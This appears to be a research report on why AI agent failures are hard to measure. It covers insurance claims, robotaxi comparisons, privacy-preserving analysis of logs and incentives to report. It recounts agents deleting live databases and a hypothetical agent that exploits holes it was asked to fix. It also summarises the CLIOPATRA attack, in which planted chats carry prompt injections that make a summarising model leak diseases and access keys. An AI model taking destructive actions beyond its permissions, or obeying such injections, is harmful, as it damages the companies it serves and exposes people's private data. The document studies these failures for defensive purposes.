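Insurers usually measure claim frequency per policy-year. For a comparison with the wider US market, Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) divides a year's claims by the average number of policies in force at the beginning and end of the year. An insurer with 90,000 policies in January and 110,000 in December would have about 100,000 policy-years, and 1,540 claims would give a frequency of 1.54%. Coalition's customers had this rate in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). It is equivalent to about one claim for every 65 policies.

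This rate covers every kind of cyber claim. Even a rate limited to claims involving agents would not measure failures per session, because a dentist with one scheduling agent and a retailer with 5,000 agents each contribute one policy-year.

Converting the rate would require the number of sessions each policyholder runs, which insurers rarely know. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in 2025. Many struggled to answer the questions because they often could not tell whether a client used AI at all, and they collected little data about it when selling a policy.

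Claim frequency and cost can also move in opposite directions. *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (Coker, 2026) reports that large US companies insured by Chubb made fewer claims in 2025 than in 2024, but that the average claim cost twice as much. The number of claims is the better measure for estimating how often agents fail, because the cost depends heavily on what the agent could reach when it failed.

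### Losses without an attacker

Whether a policy covers an agent's mistake is often unclear. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee's theft of data. In its hypothetical example, a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security holes. The agent exploits one of the holes, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company suffers a loss, but no hacker was involved and the agent had permission to access the network.

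Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla AI, a provider of insurance for AI failures, told Reuters that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some agent losses. He thinks the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, points out that the agent used a valid access token with too many permissions. A policy that defines a cyber event as an intrusion might therefore not pay. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures and could pay, depending on their exact wording.

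The problem affects some kinds of failure more than others. Hijacking involves an attacker, so it fits a cyber policy fairly well. The other three kinds don't, yet they account for most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected and a large share of those in the Agent Incident Registry. Claims data will probably overrepresent hijackings relative to accidents, even if investigators code every claim correctly.

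Salangsang also argues that a policy becomes less likely to pay as a company moves from AI that writes text to AI that carries out changes. Claims would then understate the harm from more autonomous systems, while the registry is biased the other way and makes fully autonomous systems look especially harmful.

Insurers are still deciding how to handle these cases. Serene Davis, who heads QBE's cyber business, told Reuters that cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. It is clear how this applies to a stolen password, but less clear how it applies to a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Beazley said that its customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that it is developing new cover. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA expects insurers to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to find weaknesses and carry out attacks on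 its own.

Arguments over who is responsible may delay the data further. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* summarises a report by AIUC, a company that sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC expects a business to blame the developer when an agent causes harm, and the developer to reply that the customer set the agent up badly. A loss from 2026 might then take years to appear as a settled claim with an agreed cause. According to Salangsang, the first cyber policies needed a decade of claims before everyone knew what their wording meant.

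### How new policies will change the data

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls the resulting uncertainty "silent AI" exposure. Insurers are now adding explicit wording, some to cover AI risks and others to exclude them.

Insurers are moving towards excluding AI from general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. ISO, the body that drafts much of the standard wording for US policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The main one, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by the technology. Recamara (2026) writes in *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist* that most business owners don't know about these exclusions. Salangsang reports that large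 insurers have also asked regulators to approve exclusions for policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes. Some of these would exclude any claim involving any form of AI.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly continued to cover AI-related events. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh told Reuters that underwriters see a need to keep covering such events, and most insurers are clarifying existing terms instead of adding exclusions. Coalition says that most AI risk belongs in cyber policies and in professional cover for technology companies. It sells a policy that explicitly covers "Artificial Intelligence-Related Security Events". That wording would probably help the victim of a deepfake more than a company whose agent emptied its database.

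A third group of policies covers AI failures directly. Reuters reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against risks such as false outputs, intellectual property infringement and models that perform worse than promised.

Each change would leave a different mark on future claims data:

| Change in cover | Likely effect on claims data |
|---|---|
| General liability policy excludes AI | Losses disappear, or appear only as refused claims |
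| Cyber policy explicitly includes AI | More paid claims, but insurers may file them under the security event |
| Low limit for AI losses | The payment stops at the limit, so the data understates the cost |
| Separate policy for AI failures | Clear labels, but only for the companies that buy it |
| Exclusion for failures at many companies at once | The largest events go missing |

Because of the low limits, claims figures can considerably understate losses. In Salangsang's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover has only $500,000 for AI claims. If its agent caused a $3 million loss, the insurer would record a payment of at most $500,000, a sixth of the loss.

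Separate AI policies are the most promising source of claims data, because an insurer would know from the start that AI was involved and could ask for session counts in the application. The insured companies will still be unusual, because some will buy coverage expecting trouble and insurers may turn away applicants with poor controls. A low claim rate among insured companies would therefore be weak evidence about companies that never applied.

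AI exclusions in insurance policies could also make agents look safer than they are. If half of all companies accepted a new exclusion and claims for agent losses then fell by half, an analyst who did not know about the exclusion might attribute the drop to better models. Insurers could prevent this mistake by publishing how many of their policies cover an agent's own actions and by counting refused claims as well as paid ones.

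### What insurers have found

Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, has reported how little its claims show about AI. AI rose from tenth place in its annual survey of business risks in 2025 to second in 2026. But AI isn't in the top 20 in insurance claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). The article covers a November 2026 report in which Allianz Commercial, the group's business insurance arm, says most insurers are not yet set up to track claims in which AI played a part.

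Allianz's *AI Risk*, a statement from earlier in the year, describes a large "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role but nobody can prove it. Employees may use public AI tools without approval, or software may contain undocumented AI features. An investigator who finds an empty database might then never learn that an agent emptied it. Investigators also need to decide what the insurer owes, so they may stop before establishing which kind of failure occurred, and lawyers may keep the findings confidential.

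Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's work on AI claims, says that the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is plausible, given how many filters a loss has to pass before it is confirmed, but Allianz has not published an estimate of the unconfirmed losses. Allianz also sells insurance, so it has some interest in customers believing that these losses are large.

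Allianz Commercial is developing a way to code claims by the role AI played in the loss:

| Category | Example | Could it include an agent's failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | A driver-assist system allegedly missed a vehicle in a truck's blind spot | Yes, such as an agent that deletes live records |
| AI-related loss | Investors sue a company for exaggerating its AI | Rarely |
| AI-accelerated loss | Criminals use a deepfake to commit fraud | Possibly, if attackers hijack an agent |
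| AI-dependency loss | An outage stops a retailer's AI stock planning | Only indirectly |

The retailer's case was a real claim. During an outage that AI did not cause, warehouse staff had to switch to paper, picked the wrong products and lost track of stock. Daum attributes more of the loss to the dependence on AI than to the outage.

The categories would be a clear improvement, but even "direct AI loss" combines office agents with vehicles. Two more fields, recording whether the AI acted through a tool and whose instructions it was following, would make the claims much more useful for studying agents. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, has proposed six families of AI events and examined which policies each is likely to affect. If every insurer adopts its own scheme, their totals will be as hard to compare as the survey results from IRONSCALES, RSA and Sinch.

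Older claims studies might include agent losses under other causes. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) sorts 10,402 claims by causes such as phishing, malware and staff mistakes. An insurer using these categories could reasonably file an agent's accidental deletion as a staff mistake, since a member of staff started the agent.

Allianz's report also cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative's rising incident counts. Those counts come from the AI Incident Database, so the citation is not independent evidence of the trend.

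A more widely quoted figure comes from a survey of more than 1,200 businesses about AI by the insurance broker Gallagher (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that one in five of the insurance professionals surveyed knew of a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Gallagher Re, the group's reinsurance broker, says that just over half of those cases were "fully covered", so the rest may include losses that insurers paid in part. The 70% in the invented example may therefore be generous.

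One in five professionals could know of a case even if far fewer than 20% of clients had a loss. If each professional dealt with 100 clients, and clients had losses independently, a loss rate of 0.22% would be enough to produce that result. With ten clients each, the rate would have to be 2.2%. Several professionals may also have had the same client in mind. "AI-related" could mean a deepfake fraud or a lawsuit over copyright, so we cannot tell from the survey how many of the cases involved an agent.

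The Lloyd's Market Association asked its members about possible losses rather than past ones. Among the four scenarios with enough answers to analyse, respondents considered downtime caused by an AI malfunction the most plausible, with a score of 3.42 out of 5. They expected most such losses to be fairly small, although a quarter thought one could use up a policy's full limit. No scenario received more than 19 responses, so that quarter is at most about five people. The association stresses that the answers are opinions, because claims data was lacking.

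No insurer seems to have publicly described paying a claim for something a company's own office agent did. Some may well have paid one, since insurers seldom publish individual claims and Gallagher's respondents knew of covered AI losses. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that such losses are rare.

### Criminals' AI and companies' own agents

Much of what insurers publish about AI concerns criminals who use it. For example, Hinton quotes an FBI figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025. That number contains little or no information about how often a company's own agent deletes the wrong records.

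The insurer Coalition has some of the largest relevant data. Its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses anonymised claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders to study how AI is changing cyber risk. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes one of Coalition's claims. An employee joined a video call with what looked like the chief executive of the parent company, was then referred to a law firm that did not exist, and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. AI made the fraud more convincing, but no AI agent at the victim's company failed.

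Woods, who works at Coalition, reports that overall claim frequency stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. But claims for business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a company's mailbox, became 30% more frequent in late 2025. Woods sees growing evidence that AI automation contributed to the increase.

The number of agent losses could be growing even though the total is stable. At a frequency of 1.54%, 100,000 policyholders make about 1,540 claims a year, and Coalition's 3% increase from 2024 to 2025 amounts to about 45 claims. Agent accidents could therefore add several dozen claims without changing the total more than it changes in an ordinary year.

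*Humans, Not AI, Still A Cause of Most Cyber Losses* (Jergler, 2026) reports figures from the insurer Resilience for the first half of 2026. Phishing, other manipulation of employees and transfer fraud accounted for 85.3% of its losses by value, up from 17.7% in the first half of 2024, and ransomware accounted for 73%. At least 58% of the losses must fall under both categories, which overlap because one describes how attackers got in and the other describes what they did afterwards.

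These figures are shares of money lost, so a few expensive cases can dominate them, and a hundred small agent accidents could have little visible effect. Ransomware made up only 5.8% of Resilience's claims, so the average ransomware claim cost more than 40 times as much as the average for other claims. The share of losses that came through suppliers fell from 33.5% to 2.3% in one year, mostly because there were fewer large cases.

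Jeremy Gittler, Resilience's head of claims, said that the company had seen no attacks carried out by AI without human involvement. This is useful evidence about criminals, but it doesn't address accidents caused by customers' own agents. Resilience sorts each loss by how the attack began, using categories such as social engineering, suppliers and software vulnerabilities. The only obvious categories for an accident with no attack would be "governance" or "other".

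### The example of Waymo

Robotaxis show how useful insurance claims can be under better conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. A liability claim comes from the other party in a collision, who has a reason to report the collision whether or not Waymo does. The studies divided the number of claims by miles driven, which is a suitable measure of exposure to collision risk.

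The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and adjusted the human baseline for the zip codes where the cars drove, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The second, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It added a baseline of human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, because comparing Waymo only with the average car would partly measure the benefits of newer vehicles.

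| Claims per mile, compared with | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Drivers of newer cars | 86% lower | 90% lower |

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports it. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over 50 million driverless miles. The institute counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, or about 1.3 per million miles, and a 68% reduction implies about four per million for human drivers. Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate could plausibly be between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate.

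The institute's smaller reduction is consistent with Swiss Re's, because a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind may never lead to a liability claim against Waymo. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, which the institute attributes to the small sample.

The same research shows that missing mileage data can prevent a comparison of crash rates. US companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles, but not the miles these vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The institute also identified 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that people would normally report, but it could not calculate rates for either company.

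Enterprise agents are in a worse position than Cruise and Zoox, because they lack most of what made the Waymo studies possible:

| | Waymo's cars | Enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles driven | Calls, sessions or agents, which insurers rarely receive |
| Insurance | Liability cover is compulsory almost everywhere in the US | Companies choose whether to insure and for what |
| Human baseline | Claims against drivers in the same areas | No comparable record for staff doing the same tasks |
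| Who reports the harm | Usually the other party | Often only the company that ran the agent |

Even if insurers had perfect records of agent failures, they would still lack human error rates to compare them with. If an agent sent one payment in 20,000 to the wrong account, a company would want to know whether its accounts staff did better or worse, but hardly any company counts such errors.

A narrower comparison between people and agents may be feasible for a task such as customer refunds. Refunds are easy to count, both people and agents handle them, and a customer who receives too little will complain. An insurer that covers many online shops could count the wrong refunds per 10,000 handled by each group. It would have to compare requests of similar difficulty, since shops may give people the harder cases. It would also need to check a sample for overpayments, which customers have less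 reason to report.

Even for cars, the US insurance association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). The larger Swiss Re study covers only about an eighth of the 200 million miles Waymo had driven without a human driver by February 2026.

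### Linking safeguards to claims

Insurers ask applicants about their security and later see who makes a claim, so they could in principle find out which safeguards work. Coalition has compared its customers' claim frequency with that of the US market, and it credits better security for lower losses. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of security, because an insurer chooses whom to cover, and its customers may be smaller or work in safer industries.

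A better study would compare similar policyholders of one insurer that differ in whether they require human approval before an agent deletes data or pays money. It would have to adjust for the number of sessions, because companies that use agents more may be more likely both to require approval and to have an accident. Without that adjustment, the safeguard could appear to cause claims, much as confident companies reported more incidents in RSA's survey.

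Such a study would have to be large. Suppose agents cause one claim per 1,000 policy-years and human approval halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need about 47,000 policy-years in each group. Together, the two groups would include nearly all of Coalition's policyholders for one year, provided half of them used the safeguard. If the insurer coded only a quarter of agent claims correctly, it would need about four times as many policy-years.

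An insurer could get even more convincing evidence by offering a discount for human approval to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing claims in the two halves. It would need even more customers, though, because some would decline the offer. Session logs would show much sooner whether human approval reduces common failures.

### One model at many companies

Claims data is least informative about a failure that hits many companies at once. Thousands of companies run agents on models from the same few providers. If a model update made agents misread a common accounting format, all of those companies could make the same mistake on the same day.

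For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a loss per year. Either the losses are independent, or they all come from one failure of a model that every company uses.

| Invented figures | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 100 | 100 |
| Typical year | About 100 claims | None |
| Worst year in a hundred | About 125 claims | 10,000 claims |
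| Chance of five years without a claim | Practically zero | 95% |

If an insurer records 50,000 policy-years over five years without a loss, and those policy-years are treated as independent, the upper bound on the annual risk is 0.006%. If all losses would come from a shared failure, the record contains only five independent observations, one per year, and the upper bound is 45%. Real losses will fall somewhere between these two cases, since companies use different models and give their agents different permissions.

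Salangsang cites an executive at the broker Aon who told the Financial Times that the insurance industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims caused by an error at one AI provider. If each claim cost $116,000, Coalition's average for cyber claims in 2025, the total would be $1.16 billion. AIUC's estimate of the direct damage from an AI catastrophe is far higher, at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. No such catastrophe has happened, so the estimate is untested, and AIUC sells the insurance that the estimate would justify.

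Salangsang writes that some insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, and Reuters found others discussing such exclusions. These exclusions may keep an insurer solvent, but they would remove the most important failures from its claims data. After a faulty model update, the insurer might record hundreds of refused claims, or none if its customers knew about the exclusion.

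If every claim recorded the provider, model and version, insurers could combine their records to spot failures linked to a particular model version. Twenty insurers might each receive three odd claims in the same week and see no pattern, but 60 claims involving the same model version would be hard to miss in their combined records.

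## Privacy and confidentiality

Pooling insurance claims or other records of agent failures means sharing details that companies have promised to protect. Several methods let companies release statistics without releasing the records. Most of them work better for common events than for rare ones, such as an agent deleting a live database.

### What an agent's log contains

An agent's log is unusually sensitive because it copies whatever the agent read. If an agent handles a refund, the log may hold the customer's name, address and complaint. It may also show which employee approved the payment and how quickly, which a manager could use to judge that employee. A coding agent's log can contain unreleased source code, passwords and access keys. If the agent failed because its permissions were too broad, an attacker could learn from the log how to cause the same failure until somebody narrows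 those permissions.

Removing names from an incident report may not be enough to hide which company was involved. Anyone who followed the news would recognise PocketOS in an anonymised report that a supplier of car rental software lost its live database and backups in nine seconds. The details that make a report useful to other companies, such as what the agent could access and which command it ran, are often the ones that identify the victim.

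### Limits on keeping and reusing logs

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store the text of requests or answers. If researchers later define a new kind of failure, the provider has no past text to search for it, though the customer can still keep its own log. If the contract allowed it, the provider could run a classifier on each request as it is processed and keep only a count of the flags, but nobody could then review the flagged requests to remove false alarms. Banks and hospitals probably ask for these agreements more often than most companies, so providers may have the least data on some of the deployments where failures would be most serious.

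The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts how companies can use logs they have kept. A company that collects personal data for one purpose, such as handling refunds, generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one, and it can't keep the data in identifiable form for longer than it needs. The regulation is more lenient towards research and statistics if there are safeguards. A provider that processes data on behalf of a business customer may normally use it only as that customer instructs, so a study of agent failures could require permission from thousands of customers.

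These limits do not apply to anonymous data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) summarises three criteria for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to match it to information about the same person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. A count of wrong refunds would usually meet these criteria, but a detailed account of one wrong refund might fail all three. Because the criteria protect only people, trade secrets and confidentiality clauses can still block the release of a log that contains no personal data.

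### How Clio works

Providers have tried to study conversations without showing them to anyone. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it has five main steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
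2. A second model converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A larger model reads 50 answers from each remaining group, plus 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. An auditing model rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and the system removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

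Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. It placed 94% of 19,476 invented conversations in the right broad category. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an auditing model flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final descriptions.

### Why rare failures disappear

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even if the consequences are serious, so it can't be relied on to find many of the agent failures that matter most.

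A coding agent might delete a live database while moving it to a new layout. If Clio groups sessions by the task the user wanted done, this session will join hundreds of successful database moves. Clio will keep that group, but its description probably won't mention the deletion. If Clio groups sessions by what went wrong, the deletion may end up in a small group with a few similar cases. Clio will then drop that group or merge it with other small ones under a vaguer description.

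A larger sample helps only to a limited extent. If one session in 20,000 fails, a sample of 250,000 contains about 12 failures. If each group had to include at least 50 accounts, a hypothetical minimum, the sample would need a million sessions, even if every failure came from a different account and landed in the same group. For a failure that occurs once in a million sessions, the sample would need 50 million. That would cost only about $24,000 at the 2024 price, so money is not the main obstacle.

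Yes-or-no questions are more promising. An analyst can use Clio to check whether the agent in each session deleted something the user wanted to keep, then count the answers. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, because two Clio runs on the same data produce different groups. The question has to allow for nothing having gone wrong, since Claude will otherwise find a problem in every conversation. Small counts still have to be suppressed, and readers can sometimes work them out anyway. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so exactly one must show high frustration.

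Anthropic does not apply the minimum group sizes in its own safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's safety team may therefore see a rare failure that outside researchers cannot. These investigations still exclude some customers with zero-retention agreements.

### Attempts to break the method

Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of published descriptions. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive phrases. In response, Anthropic planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which would hide even more of the rare failures.

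In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed a more active attacker. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 public chats and one invented medical chat. The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker plants one fewer chat than the minimum group size, all with the same details, so that the patient's chat completes the group. The planted chats also contain prompt injections meant to make the summarising model reveal the disease.

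When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker confidently named the disease for 17% of patients and was right every time. With Qwen models, the attacker confidently named it for 65% of patients, and 98% of those answers were right. A version of the attack aimed at coding chats extracted access keys from 56 of 100 chats, although those chats had explicitly asked for the key to appear unchanged. Clio's auditing model flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease.

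The attack is much weaker on large samples. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it worked for only 2% of patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers it impractical because an outsider would not know when a study was under way or what it was about, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected and then get past human review. Sampling does limit the attack, because the patient's chat must also be selected. If a study uses 1% of all conversations, an attack on a particular chat has at most a 1% chance of success, however many chats the attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

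For enterprise agents, the stolen keys are the more worrying result because one working key can give access to a company's systems. Stripping credentials from a log before any model reads it would be safer than relying on the model to leave them out.

Simple filters can prevent some privacy leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 invented conversations. When descriptions of conversation groups quoted from the conversations, they leaked planted text in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Combining a minimum group size of 25 with automatic redaction stopped every leak but cut the published groups from 54 to 32. The redaction rules included patterns for the planted text, so real secrets in unfamiliar formats might still get through.

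### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces judgements about what looks safe with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose 10,000 companies each say whether an agent deleted live data last quarter, and a statistician publishes the number of yes answers plus random noise. One company can change the true total by at most one. The guarantee is that including any one company's answer can raise or lower the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so nobody can learn much about a single company from the result.

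Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε provides this guarantee. The probability density of a noise value *x* is:

(ε/2) × *e*^(−ε|*x*|)

If one company changes the total by one, the noise needed to produce the same published figure also changes by one. The probability density of the noise then changes by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is the most the guarantee allows. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, and in 95% of cases it is smaller than about 3/ε, or 30.

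| ε | Standard deviation | Published figure if the true count is 3 (95% range) | Published figure if the true count is 3,000 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 to 6 | 2,997 to 3,003 |
| 0.1 | 14 | −27 to 33 | 2,970 to 3,030 |
| 0.01 | 141 | −297 to 303 | 2,700 to 3,300 |

At ε = 0.1, a true count of 3 could easily be published as 20 or −10, while a count of 3,000 would rarely be off by more than 1%. A small noisy count can still show that a failure is uncommon. If the published figure is 3, the true number is probably no higher than 33, or 0.33% of the 10,000 companies.

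More detailed statistics need more noise. If each company could report up to 50 deletions instead of a single yes, the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1 would rise to about 707. Repeated releases also weaken the privacy guarantee. Twelve monthly counts, each at ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of 1.2 for a company that appears in all of them.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system similar to Clio but with this kind of guarantee. It adds noise when it forms the groups, measures their size and counts keywords, and the model that writes the descriptions sees only the keywords. At the weakest privacy setting, the system captured 72% of the topics that a version without the guarantee found. At the strictest, it captured only 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting had a total ε of at least 4, a far looser guarantee than in the example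 of the 10,000 companies.

The noise seems to help against attacks. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their medical attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25, the share of correct answers with Claude models fell from 100% to 48%. An ε that large provides very little formal protection, so the result is better evidence about this particular attack than about the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues protect each conversation separately, which is not enough for a company whose agents run thousands of sessions. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the categories in advance and capping how much each user can add to the totals. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and product and restaurant reviews, but it could also work for agent failures if the cap applied to each company rather than each user. However,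 a new kind of failure would have no category until somebody had noticed it elsewhere.

### Adding up losses without revealing them

Differential privacy protects the published figure, but someone still has to add up the companies' answers. Cryptography makes it possible to compute the total without anyone seeing the individual answers.

For example, three companies want to know their combined losses from agent failures. A lost $200,000, B lost $500,000 and C lost nothing. Each company splits its loss into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

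| | Sent to or kept by A | Sent to or kept by B | Sent to or kept by C | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's numbers | 340 | −510 | 370 | 200 |
| B's numbers | −120 | 260 | 360 | 500 |
| C's numbers | 85 | 415 | −500 | 0 |
| Sum that each company announces | 305 | 165 | 230 | 700 |

The announced sums add up to the correct total of 700. If the companies draw the random numbers from a wide enough range, the numbers they receive reveal practically nothing about anyone's loss. But A can subtract its own 200 from the total and learn that B and C lost 500 between them. If only two companies took part, each would learn the other's loss exactly.

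SCRAM, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the same idea into practice for ordinary cyberattacks in 2020. Economists, cryptographers and policy researchers worked with a handful of large companies, which contributed data on about 50 security incidents over two years. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that each company submitted encrypted data and the system calculated totals without being able to read the data. Every participant then had to unlock the result separately, so no company could see the result without the others' consent.

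The calculation linked financial losses to the security failures behind them. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* reports that the three most costly kinds of failure, which included failing to stop malware, each caused total losses of more than $1 million. All the companies had said they blocked unauthorised ports, the numbered channels through which computers exchange data, but Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) reports that attacks through such ports caused high losses. A survey asking whether companies blocked these ports would have missed the problem, because every company would have said yes. However, the totals could not show which companies' defences had failed or why.

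A first pool of data on agent failures would probably be small too, since many companies that SCRAM approached wanted to see initial results before contributing data. Small pools are also the hardest to protect, because SCRAM's encryption hides what each company submits but not what can be inferred from the totals. Adding noise to the totals would make such inferences harder, but in a pool of fewer than ten companies, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would obscure how many had suffered a failure.

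### What each option loses

The older approach is to give the records to a trusted third party. TechBeacon's *How MIT's SCRAM could break the cyber-attack logjam* notes that governments and other organisations have run such schemes for years. The third party can read a case, ask questions and spot duplicates, which makes this the best option for accuracy. But companies often refused to take part because attackers could steal the data or staff could release it by accident.

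Researchers can also work inside a company's systems and take out only their results. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a restricted version of this that Anthropic tested with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team, and the researchers received only descriptions and totals. They first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The pilot excluded customers on business plans and the API, so it provides little evidence about enterprise agents.

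| Option | Who outside the company sees the records | Can outsiders check a case? | Can they merge duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers with full access inside one company | Those researchers | Yes | Only within that company |
| Anthropic's pilot | Nobody | No | No |
| Encrypted pooling, as in SCRAM | Nobody | No | Only if companies use shared incident numbers |

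Companies will often disagree about what counts as an agent failure, as the Replit deletion shows, so losing the ability to check a case is serious. If 50 companies each submit an encrypted count of misbehaviour, the total combines 50 interpretations of "misbehaviour", and nobody can correct it afterwards.

Duplicate reports are another problem. If a supplier's agent sends wrong invoices to five customers and all six companies report it, an encrypted pool will count six incidents, whereas someone reading the reports would probably notice the duplication. The companies could give the incident a shared number, but only after realising that they were all reporting the same one.

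Combining these options would preserve more of the evidence. Auditors could read a random sample of sessions inside each company, count failures using the same definition everywhere, and record how many sessions they checked. Only those counts would enter the encrypted pool. Companies would have to give the auditors access, and the auditors would need permission to compare incidents involving the same supplier. But someone independent would have read the cases behind the total, and the logs would never leave the companies.

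## Incentives and legal duties to report

Auditors can read a company's sessions only with its permission, and outsiders learn of most agent failures only if someone inside the company reports them. How much outsiders learn therefore depends on what each party gains or loses by reporting and on what the law requires it to report.

### Who gains and who loses

| Party | Reasons to report | Reasons to stay silent |
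|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Help from the provider or insurer, and credit for candour if the failure would have come out anyway | Lost customers, lawsuits, questions from regulators |
| Model provider | Trust, and pressure on rivals to be equally open | Lost sales, investigations |
| Security vendor | Publicity for its products | Few, unless readers could identify a client |
| Researcher | Publications, rewards for finding flaws | Legal threats, loss of access |
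| Insurer | Better estimates if other insurers share their data too | Loss of an advantage over rivals, evidence against its own policyholder |
| Employee | A chance to get the problem fixed | Blame for starting the agent, or dismissal |

A deployer that publishes an accident bears nearly all of the harm from doing so, while most of the benefit goes to other companies that can avoid the same mistake. A researcher or vendor who publishes a weakness in somebody else's product has the opposite incentives. This helps explain why disclosures and demonstrations make up more than half of the Agent Incident Registry. Extra reports of weaknesses do not make up for missing reports of accidents, such as a deletion that a company kept quiet.

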